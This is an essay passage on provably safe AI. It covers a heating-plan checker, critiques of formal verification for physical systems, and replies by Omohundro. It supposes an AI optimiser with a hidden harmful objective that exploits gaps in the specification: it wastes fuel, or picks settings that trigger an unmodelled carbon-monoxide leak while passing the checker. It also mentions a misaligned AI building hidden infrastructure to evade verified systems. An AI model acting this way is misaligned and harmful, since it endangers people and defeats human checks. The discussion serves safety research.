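Suppose the AI model contains an optimiser whose own objective is to burn as much fuel as possible. Using setting 3 throughout would burn the most, but the temperature could then reach 26.5 °C, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the plan. The settings 3, 2 and 0.5 pass the check because they keep the temperature at or below 23 °C even in the worst case. They use 5.5 units of heat instead of 4, and no plan that uses more heat could pass. The optimiser can waste this fuel because the specification doesn't mention fuel.

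The engineers could add a limit of 3 units in total, which leaves enough heat to keep the building above 17 °C. But the world model might also omit a hazard, such as a faulty flue that leaks carbon monoxide whenever the heater runs above setting 2. An optimiser that had learned about the flue, and whose objective was to harm the occupants, could submit settings of 3, 0 and 0. This plan would use 3 units of heat and the temperature would end between 17.5 and 20.5 °C, so it would pass both requirements with a valid proof, although the specification ought to forbid it.

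An honest planner might choose the same settings by accident, but an optimiser is more dangerous because it can choose them on purpose. If only one acceptable plan in a million exploited a gap, a planner choosing among them at random would almost never find it, whereas a capable optimiser might find it every time. A world model accurate enough for ordinary engineering may therefore not be accurate enough for this purpose.

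Computer hardware has already had a gap of this kind. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until electrical interference changes the bits stored nearby. A proof that assumes each instruction affects only the memory it refers to would not cover this attack. Steve Omohundro, a leading advocate of provably safe AI, uses the example to argue for more detailed models. He wants a formal model of the interference and tools that rewrite programs so they provably never read memory in a dangerous pattern.

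### Can anyone prove things about the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that these proposals promise far more than formal verification can deliver. A proof concerns a set of symbols and rules, and nobody has a complete set of usable rules for the physical world. He pointed out that engineers had no guarantees of this kind for any physical system in use, even though a proof that a drone could never crash would be extremely valuable.

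His best example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and by one estimate software accounted for about 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

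Biology is much harder to model. Omohundro and Max Tegmark had suggested that machines that make DNA should have to prove that their products are safe. Dickson replied that predicting the effects of a new virus would require a detailed simulation of a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated.

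Even with perfect rules, a simulation needs accurate data about its starting point. A project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct errors in the map. At that rate, a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson also asks how a customer could know that a machine matches the one described in its proof. Somebody would have to keep inspecting the hardware for defects and hidden changes.

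These are strong objections to any promise that a machine will never cause harm, but they apply less to narrower specifications. One critic of Dickson pointed to an example from Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Meeting this specification could mean checking each order against a list, which doesn't require simulating a human body. The guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and an optimiser would have a strong incentive to look for one.

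Software has a similar problem. A programmer might prove that a program never crashes or reveals a password, but another commenter asked how anyone could prove that its ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server. That proof would need a specification describing every way the rest of the world could go wrong. I think this difficulty is more fundamental than the shortage of computing power, because faster computers would not supply the specification.

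Omohundro replied that his critics had misunderstood his aim. He wants engineers to design systems whose important properties they can prove. For instance, an engineer can stop a long search after a fixed time and switch to a safe alternative, much as Melo and colleagues would limit an agent's steps. He doesn't claim that formal methods can find rules to guarantee every desirable property. He mainly wants to protect software, cryptographic keys and hardware from attacks by AI systems, which is more achievable than proving that an AI system will always behave well.

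He also argued that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, every safety property that holds has a formal proof, but the theorem guarantees only a proof of whatever follows logically from a given set of axioms. A heater might be safe for a reason that the axioms leave out, in which case no proof of its safety from those axioms would exist. The theorem also doesn't help if the axioms describe the heater incorrectly.

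### What proof would cost in capability

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one safety method among several but objects to the idea that it could replace the others. He thinks *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* moves the problem without solving it, because people still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to identify particular threats and ask whether each is likely to cause harm.

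Some advocates want AI systems to write conventional, formally verified software that people would use instead of generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours such software, but his other objection is that it probably won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Developers would still use neural networks for those tasks and still have to deal with the risks.

A checker for plans partly avoids this objection because the untrusted network can remain as capable as its developers can make it. But the checker rejects even a good plan if the network has no proof for it. In the heating example, it rejects a plan to use setting 3 throughout, even on a freezing day when that would be safe, unless the world model includes the weather forecast. The more cautious the world model is, the more useful plans the checker rejects. For writing an essay or negotiating a contract,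 it's hard even to say what the specification should be.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a more abstract version of this trade-off. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can meet all three definitions. Always matching human ability is a very demanding requirement, so the result doesn't rule out a system that is safe and extremely useful but sometimes declines to answer. It suggests, though, that a system with a strict guarantee will sometimes have to decline when a person could have answered.

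Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits. In ongoing work, Young proves that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, as is verifying ReLU networks. This difficulty matters less for a checker that receives a finished proof, because the untrusted model has to do the hard search. If the model can't find a proof, the system uses its default action and loses some capability, but remains safe according to the world model.

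Advances in AI could make proofs much easier to find. Omohundro expects AI systems to do nearly all of this work. A commenter replying to him added that people need to prove a reusable component correct only once. One team took seven and a half hours of computing time to verify a chip's division circuit, but the result applies to every chip that follows the design. Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs, but doubts that it will soon provide complete world models or the data they need, which he considers the greater obstacles.

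Both men see a use for verified parts in a system that is not fully verified. Omohundro regards this as temporary, because attackers can exploit any part without a proof. When a commenter suggested that a misaligned AI could avoid the verified infrastructure by building its own somewhere hidden, he agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term designs would require all AI systems to run on a single, proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous.
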